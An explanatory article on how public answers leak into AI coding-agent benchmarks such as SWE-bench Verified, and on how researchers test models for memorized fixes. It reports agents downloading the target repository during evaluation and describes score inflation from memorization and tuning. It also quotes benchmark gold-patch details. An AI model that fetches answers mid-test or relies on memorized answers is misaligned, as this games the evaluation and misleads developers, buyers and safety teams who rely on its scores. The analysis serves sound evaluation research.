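# Data leakage and aging in benchmarks for AI software-engineering agents

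## How issue-repair benchmarks are built and scored

In an issue-repair benchmark, an AI system tries to fix real software issues that the projects' developers have already resolved. A fix counts as working if it passes a set of tests. The best-known family of these benchmarks began with SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. Scores on SWE-bench and its successors have since become a standard way to compare AI coding agents, programs in which a language model reads a codebase, runs commands and edits files by itself.

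The tasks come from open-source projects, whose code and discussions are public. This makes the tasks realistic and easy to collect, but it means the answers are public too. A fixed set of tasks becomes a less useful measure of ability over time because models train on the answers, agents look them up, people find faults in the tests, and the leading systems eventually solve nearly all the tasks.

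### From pull request to task

Many open-source developers work on GitHub, a website that hosts code in repositories, which contain a project's files and their history. Users file issues to report bugs or request features. A developer with a solution proposes a pull request, a set of code changes that often includes new tests, and the maintainers merge it if they accept it. An issue and a merged pull request that includes tests therefore provide most of what a benchmark task needs: a problem, a reference solution and a way to score other solutions.

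Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from pull requests in three stages. They first collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories. They then kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Finally, they applied each candidate's test changes and ran the tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request. They kept a candidate if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every 40 pull requests collected.

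The dataset documentation of SWE-bench lists what each task record holds. There is the issue text, and a reference to the exact state of the repository before the fix. There is the gold patch, the code change with which the project's developers fixed the issue. The record also names two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' fix is in place. They check whether a patch resolves the issue.
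- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix. They catch a patch that breaks something else.

Sixty percent of the original tasks have a single fail-to-pass test, and the median task has 51 further tests to check that existing behavior still works. The agent receives the issue text and the old code but sees none of these tests. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The gold patch adds or removes only about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit.

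The gold patch is in the same public record as the question. The documentation labels the patch "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

### A worked example: django__django-11099

Task names combine the repository's owner, the repository and the number of the pull request. The task django__django-11099 thus comes from pull request 11099 to Django, a framework for building websites in Python. It concerns the check that Django runs on a new username. Before the fix, as the old copy in Debian's *validators.py* shows, the check used this regular expression, a compact pattern that a piece of text must match:

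`^[\w.@+-]+$`

The `^` marks the start of the text. The brackets permit letters, digits and the underscore (all covered by `\w`), plus `.`, `@`, `+` and `-`. The `+` after the brackets means "one or more of these", and `$` marks the end. The flaw is that in Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline, the invisible character that ends a line. A username ending in a newline therefore passed the check.

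*UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse's bug report, explained this quirk and proposed `\A[\w.@+-]+\Z`, in which `\A` and `\Z` stand for the absolute start and end of the text. A contributor then confirmed that `^` and `\A` behave identically in this setting and restored the `^`. The gold patch changes the end of the pattern from `$` to `\Z` in two validators, one that accepts only unaccented letters and one that accepts other alphabets.

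Django's tests for the two username validators, which Debian's *test_validators.py* reproduces from a later release, give each validator a list of names to accept and a list to reject. The list to reject includes "trailingnewline" followed by a newline. The test fails under the old pattern, which accepts that name, and passes under the new one. Other tests in the file check behavior that the username fix does not change, such as the minimum length of a password, and tests of this kind serve as pass-to-pass tests.

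An agent that copied Grosse's suggestion would write a different patch from the developers', but the patch would still behave correctly on every username. It would therefore pass grading by tests, though it would fail a text comparison with the developers' patch. The example also shows how easy an answer can be to find, since the corrected line appears in the source code that Django publishes with its documentation, and the bug report contains most of the solution. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) regard suggested fixes like Grosse's as an ordinary feature of good bug reports rather than a flaw in the benchmark, since a working engineer would have the same help.

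### Agents, scaffolds and the resolve rate

A language model only produces text, so to repair a repository it needs a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The scaffold gives the model the issue text. The model replies with an action, such as a search for the word "UsernameValidator", and the scaffold carries it out and returns the output. This exchange repeats until the model signals that it has finished, and its edits are then graded as a patch. SWE-agent, an early scaffold, gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that checks for errors and a search tool.

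To grade the patch, the benchmark's software applies it to the old code and runs both groups of tests. The task counts as resolved only if every one of them passes. The resolve rate is then

resolve rate = 100 × (number of tasks resolved) / (number of tasks attempted)

There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one unrelated test scores zero, the same as an empty patch. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a resolve rate of 33.2% means 166 resolved tasks.

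In the first results, from 2023, a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model wrote a patch in one pass, without an agent. Claude 2, the best model in Jimenez and colleagues' main comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when given exactly the files that the developers had edited.

Better scaffolds later raised scores a great deal without any change to the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4's scores on a 300-task subset ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval scaffold to 28.3% with a scaffold named CodeR. Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold. A resolve rate therefore measures a model and scaffold together, and it is hard to compare models that ran in different scaffolds. For this reason, the maintainers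 of SWE-bench publish a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold, which provides only a command line.

Two further choices can change the reported score. Some scaffolds produce several patches and submit the most promising, which costs more and tends to score higher than a single attempt. The number of tasks scored can also vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports results on only 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones the research group could validate on its own machines.

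### How SWE-bench Verified was made

Some of the original 2,294 tasks were close to impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the new code issues a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see. An agent could fix the reported fault sensibly and still fail. This is a broken task, meaning one whose grade may not reflect whether the solution is correct.

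In 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team set out to remove such tasks by hand. They recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review a random sample of 1,699 problems from the original set. Three reviewers separately judged whether each problem's issue text was too vague and whether its fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, rating each concern from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe. They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for the fix. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of its three reviewers rated either concern 2 or higher.

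OpenAI made the filtering rule deliberately strict. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the process discarded 68.3% in all. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the roughly 540 problems that remained. OpenAI included as many of the longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. The problems still come from the same 12 Python repositories.

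GPT-4o, OpenAI's model of the time, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified with the best open-source scaffold. Verified's larger share of easy tasks accounts for some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed tasks that no agent could pass.

The remaining tasks are a fairly narrow sample of programming. The reviewers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take over an hour. Those estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain report that the evaluation group METR had engineers attempt four of the "under 15 minutes" fixes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is evidence that an agent can make small, well-described repairs to famous Python projects, but it is weaker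 evidence of how the agent would perform on a company's private code, which no model has been trained on.

### Contamination, leakage, saturation and aging

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test using the username task. When OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the identifier django__django-11099 and no other details of the task, the model reproduced the change from `$` to `\Z`, down to the line numbers. Such recall of task-specific material from training is called memorization. Contamination can improve a model's results even without memorization. OpenAI compares this to students who do better on an exam because they saw it in advance, even if they could not recite the answers. The risk of contamination depends partly on a model's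 training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting training data. An issue resolved in 2019 predates the cutoff of every current model.

In test-time leakage, the agent gains access to the solution while working on the task. A model that had never encountered the username bug could still open Django's website during the test and copy the corrected line. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 642 tasks with internet access, and in 25 of the runs the agent downloaded the repository it was supposed to repair. Cutting the network connection prevents such downloads but doesn't address contamination, because the model retains what it learned in training.

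A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Even a flawless and perfectly secret benchmark saturates once agents become good enough. On the same 642 tasks, now with the network closed, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved 99.1%. This two-task gap is well within the margin of chance.

Benchmark aging is the broader term for a fixed benchmark's loss of power to measure ability, whether through contamination, leakage, exposed faults or saturation. SWE-bench Verified is the clearest example. OpenAI introduced it in August 2024 as a more reliable measure and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, although its 500 tasks had not changed. A rise in the resolve rate from 75% to 80% might come from a better model, a better scaffold, more exposure to the answers or some mixture of these, and that number alone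 is not enough to tell which.

### Who relies on the scores

AI laboratories use resolve rates to show progress, and smaller firms use them to win attention. Verified scores became a standard part of new model announcements. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined 178 entries on two of the public rankings and found that most came from industry, especially small companies and large listed corporations. Entrants do not have to explain how their systems work, so a company can advertise a result and keep its methods private.

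Dan and colleagues note that practitioners choose models and scaffolds by their scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench that Deng, Da and colleagues introduced in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Some practitioners no longer rely on public tests alone. Replit, whose customers build software by instructing an agent, selects its models with its own benchmark. One reason, Catasta (2026) writes in *ViBench 2.0*, is that many existing coding benchmarks are near saturation.

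The scores also inform safety decisions. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations to track whether its models could complete software tasks unaided. That ability was a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities in its models. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that such measurements inform deployment decisions, and that flawed ones can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to release. Outside the AI labs, the Center for AI Safety follows SWE-Bench Pro on a public dashboard, which its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* presents as a way to ground discussions of AI safety.

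For a buyer, an inflated score is the worse error, because contamination or leakage may have produced it, and neither will help the model with the buyer's own code. For a safety team, a score that is too low can be worse, because broken tasks may hide an ability the model already has. OpenAI said it built SWE-bench Verified because the original benchmark underestimated its models.

### Timeline

- **October 2023:** Jimenez and colleagues release SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks. Claude 2 resolves 1.96%.
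- **August 2024:** OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench release SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks. GPT-4o resolves 33.2%.
- **September 2025:** Scale AI releases SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 public tasks. GPT-5 leads with 23.3%, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI stops reporting scores on Verified, where the best result stands at 80.9%, and recommends SWE-Bench Pro.
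- **Between February and October 2026:** OpenAI withdraws that recommendation after an audit. The best score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro has reached 80.3%.
- **October 2026:** Dan and colleagues release SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired set of 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4%.

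## How benchmark answers enter training data

A benchmark's answers can enter a model's training data even if no one adds the benchmark itself. AI developers train models on code from the same open-source projects that supply SWE-bench's tasks. Leading developers rarely disclose their training data. Much of the evidence therefore comes from The Stack v2, a public collection of code that the research collaboration BigCode released in 2024. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, describes The Stack v2 as the current industry standard.

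### Repository snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of a repository at one moment. To build The Stack v2, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024) used a snapshot of each GitHub repository, taking the latest version of its main branch from an archive dated September 6, 2023.

A recent snapshot of a repository contains old fixes because programmers build on repaired code and seldom undo the repairs. Django's maintainers corrected the username pattern in 2019, and later copies of the file include the corrected line. A snapshot from 2023 therefore contains the answer to a task from 2019, although nothing in the file marks the line as a bug fix. A snapshot lacks the answer only if it was taken before the maintainers merged the fix or after later work removed it.

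Developers could avoid some of these answers by training on older snapshots, but they have good reason not to. A model trained on outdated code is more likely to call functions that no longer exist. Developers therefore tend to collect code close to the training cutoff, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, point out. They compared six bug-fixing benchmarks with The Stack v2:

| Benchmark | Language | Tasks | Source repositories in The Stack v2 | Patches in The Stack v2 |
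|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Python | 500 | 100% | 78.9% |
| BugsInPy | Python | 500 | 100% | 67.0% |
| BugSwarm | Python | 170 | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench (Java part) | Java | 128 | 100% | 62.4% |
| Defects4J | Java | 835 | 100% | 71.8% |
| GrowingBugs | Java | 1,839 | 97.8% | 78.0% |

For every benchmark, The Stack v2 includes over 85% of the source repositories and well over half of the patches. The archive behind it is a month older than SWE-bench, so it cannot contain the SWE-bench dataset, but it held nearly four-fifths of the answers to what became SWE-bench Verified. The answers to 3.2% of the tasks had already disappeared from the projects' current code and remained only in The Stack v2, probably through outdated copies in other people's repositories.

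These counts cover one public dataset and do not prove that a particular commercial model trained on the same files. However, Wu and colleagues tested model outputs and found signs of all the Verified repositories in every closed model they analyzed.

Newer training sets often also include a repository's history, meaning every past version of every file, so that models learn how programmers change code. This history can repeat a benchmark answer many times. If a maintainer fixes a file and colleagues then edit other parts of it 20 times, the history holds 20 more versions containing the fix. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) counted such versions for 2,229 SWE-bench tasks. The median fix reappears in 18 later versions of the files it changed on a project's main branch, and in 24 across all branches. The median for individual projects ranges from 10 in Django and Astropy to 44 in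 Matplotlib.

Earlier research found that models memorize a passage more readily the more often it occurs in training, but that research covered only exact repeats. Chopra did not train any models, so it is unknown whether 18 near-identical versions also increase memorization, or whether they affect scores at all.

### Issues, pull requests and release notes

A repository snapshot provides the repaired code without the problem statement, but issue and pull-request threads can provide both. Lozhkov and colleagues included GitHub issues in The Stack v2 along with their comments, where users often suggest fixes. They also included pull requests that maintainers had approved or merged, with the title, description, reviewers' remarks and changed lines. One pull-request record can contain a problem, its gold patch and the tests later used to grade solutions.

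The Stack v2 includes only a sample of these records. Lozhkov and colleagues kept about 100 pull requests from each repository that had more than 1,000 suitable ones. Any one fix from a project as large as Django is therefore probably absent from the pull-request data, even if it is in the snapshot.

Other datasets deliberately pair questions with answers. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026) links issues to the pull requests that contain the code changes, because such pairs can teach a model to edit code in response to an issue. The paper also screens its dataset for benchmark material, since an unscreened version could include SWE-bench tasks almost in full.

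Release notes are a less obvious source. They list what changed in each version of a program, which can be enough to reveal what a hidden test requires. OpenAI found an example in the task django__django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter named `edit_only` that the issue text does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task anyway. Its reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes list it under version 4.1. The model could have learned about the parameter from the release notes without seeing the patch. The Stack v2 also contains this kind of material, because Lozhkov and colleagues collected the documentation of popular Python packages.

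### Copies of the benchmark and posted solutions

The benchmark itself has been a source of answers since October 2023. Anyone may copy its records, including the gold patches, into an evaluation tool, a course or another dataset.

*AgentSeal*, an audit by the makers of a tool of the same name, looked for such copies of SWE-Bench Pro. It found text from the gold patch in other repositories for 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%). The auditors expect these copies to include forks (other users' copies of a whole repository), teaching material and other benchmarks' files. They had no dates for the copies, so they treat the 32% as a measure of how available the answers are, not as a contamination rate.

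The copies also weaken a legal safeguard. SWE-Bench Pro draws its public tasks from projects with licenses such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Commercial AI developers may prefer to avoid such code, and The Stack v2 excludes it. But The Stack v2 accepts files without a license, so a copied file could get in if whoever copied it did not include the license.

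Agents' own solutions are also public. The SWE-bench rankings include public logs of what each system did, and Wu and colleagues were able to analyze 123 submissions for Verified alone. A frequently solved task may therefore have dozens of working patches online, many written differently from the developers' fix. It is unknown how many of these logs have ended up in training data.

### Practice tasks and tuning

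After training a model on large amounts of text and code, developers often train it further on practice tasks. The model works as an agent, tests check its patches, and the successful attempts become training examples. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) notes that the main collections of practice tasks still rely largely on existing GitHub repositories. The makers of these collections therefore have to keep benchmark material out, and some are stricter about it than others.

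Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 tasks from 11 repositories, none of which SWE-bench uses. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, generated about 50,000 tasks by planting bugs in 128 repositories and also excluded all 12 SWE-bench repositories. *daVinci-Env* (2026), which offers 45,300 tasks, describes a narrower filter that removes tasks found in SWE-bench Verified. Such a filter can leave in other tasks from the same repositories.

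Comparing task names is an even weaker check, because the same fix can appear under two different names. One collection labels a task by its repository and a code for the exact version, while SWE-bench uses the pull-request number. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) therefore mainly compares repositories. Of Verified's 12 repositories, only Flask appeared in its training data, with one task in each of two 7,500-task sets, and neither was the Flask task that Verified uses.

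Even drawing practice tasks from separate repositories does not guarantee full independence from a benchmark. *ThunderSync* (2026) points out that SWE-smith's developers gave a problem statement from SWE-bench Verified as a style example to the model that wrote issue texts. It also warns that the underlying model may have been trained on benchmark content before it was given any practice tasks. SWE-smith's trained model, for example, started from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder and learned from 5,016 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Excluding 12 repositories from the practice tasks does not remove them from what Qwen or Claude had already learned.

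Tuning can also raise scores, even when the training data contains no answers. A team may try many prompts, scaffolds and training runs, and keep the combination that scores highest on SWE-bench Verified. Some of these choices will help with software work in general, but others will help only with the benchmark's 500 tasks. Martinez and Franch list this among the known limits of SWE-bench scores.

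Pan and colleagues found that models consistently did worse on SWE-Gym than on SWE-bench. They mention as one possible reason that both models and scaffolds may be overfitted to SWE-bench. But SWE-Gym is also harder. Its reference fixes change about 70 lines on average, compared with 33 in SWE-bench, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from overfitting.

### Three levels of exposure

These routes can give a model different advantages. Training may make it familiar with the repository, give it information about a particular issue, or let it reproduce the patch from memory.

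Yang and colleagues tested how much it helps a model to be familiar with a repository, meaning to know how its files fit together and how its programmers usually solve problems. They used 22 Verified tasks from SymPy, a mathematics library. They planted artificial bugs in a copy of SymPy older than any of the 22 tasks and trained a small model on 700 successful repairs. It resolved 21.2% of the tasks, while the same model trained on 700 repairs from 100 different repositories resolved 13.6%. A larger model that had already trained on SWE-smith improved from 33.3% to 42.4% after additional training on SymPy. The SymPy training data contained none of the 22 fixes, so familiarity alone seems to have helped. But each gain is only about two tasks, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

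A programmer who has worked on SymPy for years has the same advantage, which is a real skill but specific to that project.

A model may have learned something about a specific issue or its outcome, as GPT-5.2 had with `edit_only`, but still have to write the fix. A model that recalls the patch can skip most of that work, as Gemini 3 Flash did when it reproduced the username fix from little more than the task's name.

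A model that saw a patch in training may not recall it when needed. Wu and colleagues examined 30 Verified tasks that all ten top submissions failed, even though the models had probably seen the patches. In 16 of these tasks, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place. One task needed a one-line change to a Django function that returns the name of a time zone, but an agent edited a database function in a different file. The issue text rarely includes the location of the fault, and a remembered fix is of little use until the agent finds the right function.

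### Why exposure tends to grow

As each new generation of models is trained with a later cutoff, more of the patches in a fixed benchmark predate that cutoff. This process is nearly complete for SWE-bench Verified, because most of its patches predate 2023, and Wu and colleagues report that almost every leading model they studied, apart from GPT-4, has a cutoff in 2024 or later.

But the number of copies keeps rising. In Chopra's data, the typical fix appeared in 8 later versions of its files within a year, and in 18 by October 2026. Only models with cutoffs in October 2023 or later could have trained on the SWE-bench dataset, discussions of it or agents' posted solutions, and each new ranking or evaluation tool adds more such material.

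Newer models aren't necessarily more exposed to benchmark answers. A developer can filter its training data more carefully than it did for its previous model, and programmers sometimes rewrite the code that contained a fix. But outsiders usually cannot check the filtering, and old copies of the code stay online after programmers rewrite it.

### How memory changes a score

A simple model shows what exposure can do to a resolve rate. Let *m* be the share of tasks that a system remembers well enough to help it. Let *r*₀ be its resolve rate without such memory and *r*₁ its resolve rate with it. The reported score *S* is then

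*S* = (1 − *m*)*r*₀ + *m* · *r*₁

Suppose that a system resolves 60% of tasks unaided and 90% of those it remembers. If it remembers a tenth of the benchmark, its score is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 63%. If its successor is no more capable but remembers half of the benchmark, the score is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%. The benchmark would show a gain of 12 points where there was no gain in ability. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

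Memorization can also reverse a ranking. Another system that resolves 70% of unfamiliar tasks and 90% of memorized ones would score 72% if it had memorized a tenth of the benchmark. It would rank below the 75% system despite being better at unfamiliar tasks.

The formula can also be written as *S* = *r*₀ + *m*(*r*₁ − *r*₀), so the inflation equals the share of tasks remembered times the benefit of remembering them. The inflation shrinks as models improve. For example, a system that resolves 95% of tasks unaided and 98% with memory gains only 1.5 percentage points from remembering half of them.

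Remembered tasks may be easier than unfamiliar ones even apart from memory, since a small fix to a famous project is easy both to make and to memorize. The model treats the two groups as otherwise equally hard. If the remembered tasks are easier, comparing the two groups' scores would exaggerate the benefit of memory.

### Canary strings, passwords and filters

OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect published tasks with passwords, and that AI developers strictly filter documents containing canary strings out of their training data. A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark makers put in a benchmark's files so that developers can search for it. The filtering fails if a developer doesn't run the search, or if someone copies a task without the string.

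A password keeps automated collection programs from reading a benchmark's files, even if the makers give the password to anyone who asks. This protection fails if one user uploads the unlocked files to GitHub. Neither a password nor a canary string can fully protect issue-repair benchmarks, because the original fixes remain in the projects' public repositories without either.

Data filtering looks for the answers themselves, but a developer has to know what to look for. Lozhkov and colleagues removed material from five earlier benchmarks, mostly of programming exercises, and SWE-bench was not among them. They did not filter the documentation at all. Chopra's analysis suggests how the common methods would handle a repository's history:

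- A list of banned repositories removes only the copies it names. Forks and copies under other names stay in.
- Deleting files identical to the repaired one removes a single version and leaves the 18 or so later ones.
- Standard tools for removing near-duplicates group similar files and keep one from each group. The one they keep may contain the fix.
- A search for the patch's own lines finds all the versions Chopra counted, provided that it covers every version on every branch. It is less reliable for short patches, whose lines may also occur in unrelated code. In 23% of the SWE-bench tasks, the patch adds no more than two substantial lines.

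A text search also misses paraphrases of the issue and agents' solutions that are worded differently. *ThunderSync* therefore calls for people to inspect the origins of suspicious tasks. They can do this for a set of practice tasks, but hardly for hundreds of millions of files.

When training data includes a repository's full history, a developer can keep a benchmark fix out by excluding everything written from the fix onward, but this also removes all the newer code. A developer can instead delete only the file versions that contain the fix, but the newest version left of each affected file then predates the fix, so the model trains on outdated code that still has the bug.

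## Testing whether a model remembers a task

Outsiders can seldom check what a developer filtered out of its training data, so they test models for memorized benchmark answers. They ask a model for something it should not be able to work out from the prompt, such as the location of a bug in code it cannot see. A correct answer may come from memory, but capable models also guess well. The test therefore needs a control set of similar tasks that the model cannot have seen in training. If the model does much better on the benchmark than on the control tasks, memory becomes a more likely explanation.

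### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the name of a repository and the text of an issue. Each model had to name one file that a developer would need to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of any file in the gold patch. The best model, OpenAI's o3, named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

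A model can get a path right without having seen the task. For example, the task django__django-11451 concerns a login function in a component called ModelBackend. Django programmers write this component in their settings as `django.contrib.auth.backends.ModelBackend`, which spells out the path of the file, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. Anyone who has read Django's documentation could name that file. Some issue texts include the path itself, or an import statement that contains most of it.

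Liang and colleagues therefore scored the models a second time without such issue texts, and they ran the same probe on several control sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Range across ten models | Average | Average without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 217 | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
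| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

The ranges and averages come from the scores in the paper's charts. The paper's text gives different figures for two rows, 50–68% for the newer issues and at most 53% for the other projects. Scores were lower still on 75 tasks from C# projects and 39 very short refactoring requests, but those tasks differ from SWE-bench in too many ways to be good controls.

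The newer issues help separate memory of an issue from familiarity with a project. A model that simply knows Django well should locate a new Django bug almost as easily as an old one. Yet the models scored an average of 17 points lower on the newer issues than on Verified, and did no better on them than on projects outside SWE-bench. Familiarity with the 12 repositories therefore seems to explain little of their advantage on Verified. Liang and colleagues argue that the models also do better on those repositories in general. The ranges in their text support this, but their charts do not.

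The comparison may understate the gap. The newer issues mostly postdate SWE-bench's collection of tasks in 2023, but some of the models have later training cutoffs and may have trained on a number of those fixes too. The comparison may also overstate the gap, because developers rename and move files, and a model with outdated knowledge of a project may give a path that no longer exists. The manual screening of Verified for clear issue texts cannot account for much of the gap, since the models did almost as well on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified.

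Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, used a stricter control. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks from January and September 2025, after the cutoff of November 2024 that they give for the models. These tasks came from SWE-rebench, a live benchmark. The researchers also drew 500 issues from BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from many projects, using five Python repositories that are not in Verified. The models received either the issue text alone or the issue text with a list of the repository's file paths. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

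| Task set | Tasks | Issue only: all files correct | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files correct | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 65.0% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 500 | 12.2% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 109 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 50 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 74.0% |

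From the issue text alone, the model named every file in the fix more than five times as often on Verified as on BeetleBox. Much of this difference probably comes from the number of files in each fix. Most Verified fixes change a single file, so naming one correct file is usually enough. On BeetleBox the model often named one correct file but not the rest, which suggests that many of those fixes span several files. It is fairer to count the tasks where the model named at least one correct file, which it did 1.7 times as often on Verified as on BeetleBox and about twice as often on Verified as on SWE-rebench.

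The gap narrows further when the model is given the list of files, and it disappears on the January tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could evidently pick out a relevant file in an unseen task when it had the list. Its advantage on Verified was that it knew the paths without one. It could have remembered the tasks, or it could have known better how those 12 projects name their files. Liang and colleagues' results on newer issues are evidence against the second explanation but do not rule it out.

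### Reproducing the code

A file path contains little information, so Liang and colleagues also asked eight of the models to write code. They took each file that a gold patch changes and deleted the functions that the patch modifies. The model received the rest of the file, the issue text and the names of the missing functions. It had to write those functions in full without seeing their arguments or documentation.

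Liang and colleagues scored the model's output by its 5-gram overlap with the developers' repaired code, which is the share of 5-grams in the output that also occur in the repaired code. A 5-gram is a run of five consecutive tokens, which are the words, symbols or word fragments that a model processes. If each word is one token, the line `if username is None or password is None` begins with the 5-gram `if username is None or`.

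Claude Opus 4 had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on Verified. Its overlap fell to 28.7% on other SWE-bench tasks, 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on the other Python projects. This pattern was much weaker in some of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored 8.3% on Verified and 6.1% on the newer issues, but 11.5% on the C# tasks, so its overlap gives little reason to suspect special knowledge of Verified.

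High overlap can also mean that a model remembers the function but not the fix, because a gold patch often changes only a few lines and leaves the rest of the function unchanged. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each output with both the buggy and the repaired code. On Verified, Claude Opus 4's output overlapped 6.2 percentage points more with the repaired code, but on the newer issues it overlapped 2 points more with the buggy code. The model had the issue text in both cases, and that text could have steered it toward the repair. The reversal is therefore better evidence than the Verified result alone that the model remembered some of the fixes.

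In a third test, the models saw only the code preceding each change, without the issue text, and had to continue it. A task counted as remembered if the model exactly reproduced at least one changed block. The share of remembered tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Some changed blocks are a single line that is easy to predict from the preceding code. Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified, without a control, so it is impossible to say how many matches would occur by chance.

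### Questioning a model about a task

In February 2026 OpenAI reported a more persistent method, in which one model repeatedly prompts another. For every task in Verified, GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's name, issue text, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, it adapted its approach to what earlier replies had revealed. It could change its instructions and questions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply.

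After each turn, another model judged how much new, task-specific information the answer contained and graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the solution and could have revealed parts of it, so a second judge checked the strong cases for such leaks. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of the issue text for at least some tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many. It also did not report a test on tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often the judges mistake a good guess for memory. The closest thing to a control is SWE-Bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

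The published examples differ in strength. Gemini's answer on the username task is the clearest, since the prompt gave little beyond the task's name. For django__django-11451, GPT-5.2 received the name and a fragment of the issue title, which asks Django not to query the database "when username is None". It named the right file, class and method, and produced the line that the developers had added:

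`if username is None or password is None:`

The fragment mentions only the username, so GPT-5.2's check on the password suggests that the model remembered the fix. OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the new line in the wrong place, so it seems not to have remembered exactly where the fix goes. Some websites identify users by another field, such as an email address, so Django's function looks for that field if the username is missing. The gold patch adds its check after this step, but GPT-5.2 put the check before it, so its version would turn away users who log in with that other field.

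In the task astropy__astropy-13236, Astropy's developers stopped the astronomy library from automatically converting a certain type of data. Given a prompt describing this change, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function, quoted a two-line comment and reproduced the four lines of code beneath it. The gold patch contains all six lines, but only because it deletes them. They were in Astropy before the fix, so the model could have learned them from an older copy of the library without seeing the solution. An agent working on the task can also read them in the repository it receives. The model remembered Astropy's code in detail, but this is weak evidence that it remembered the fix.

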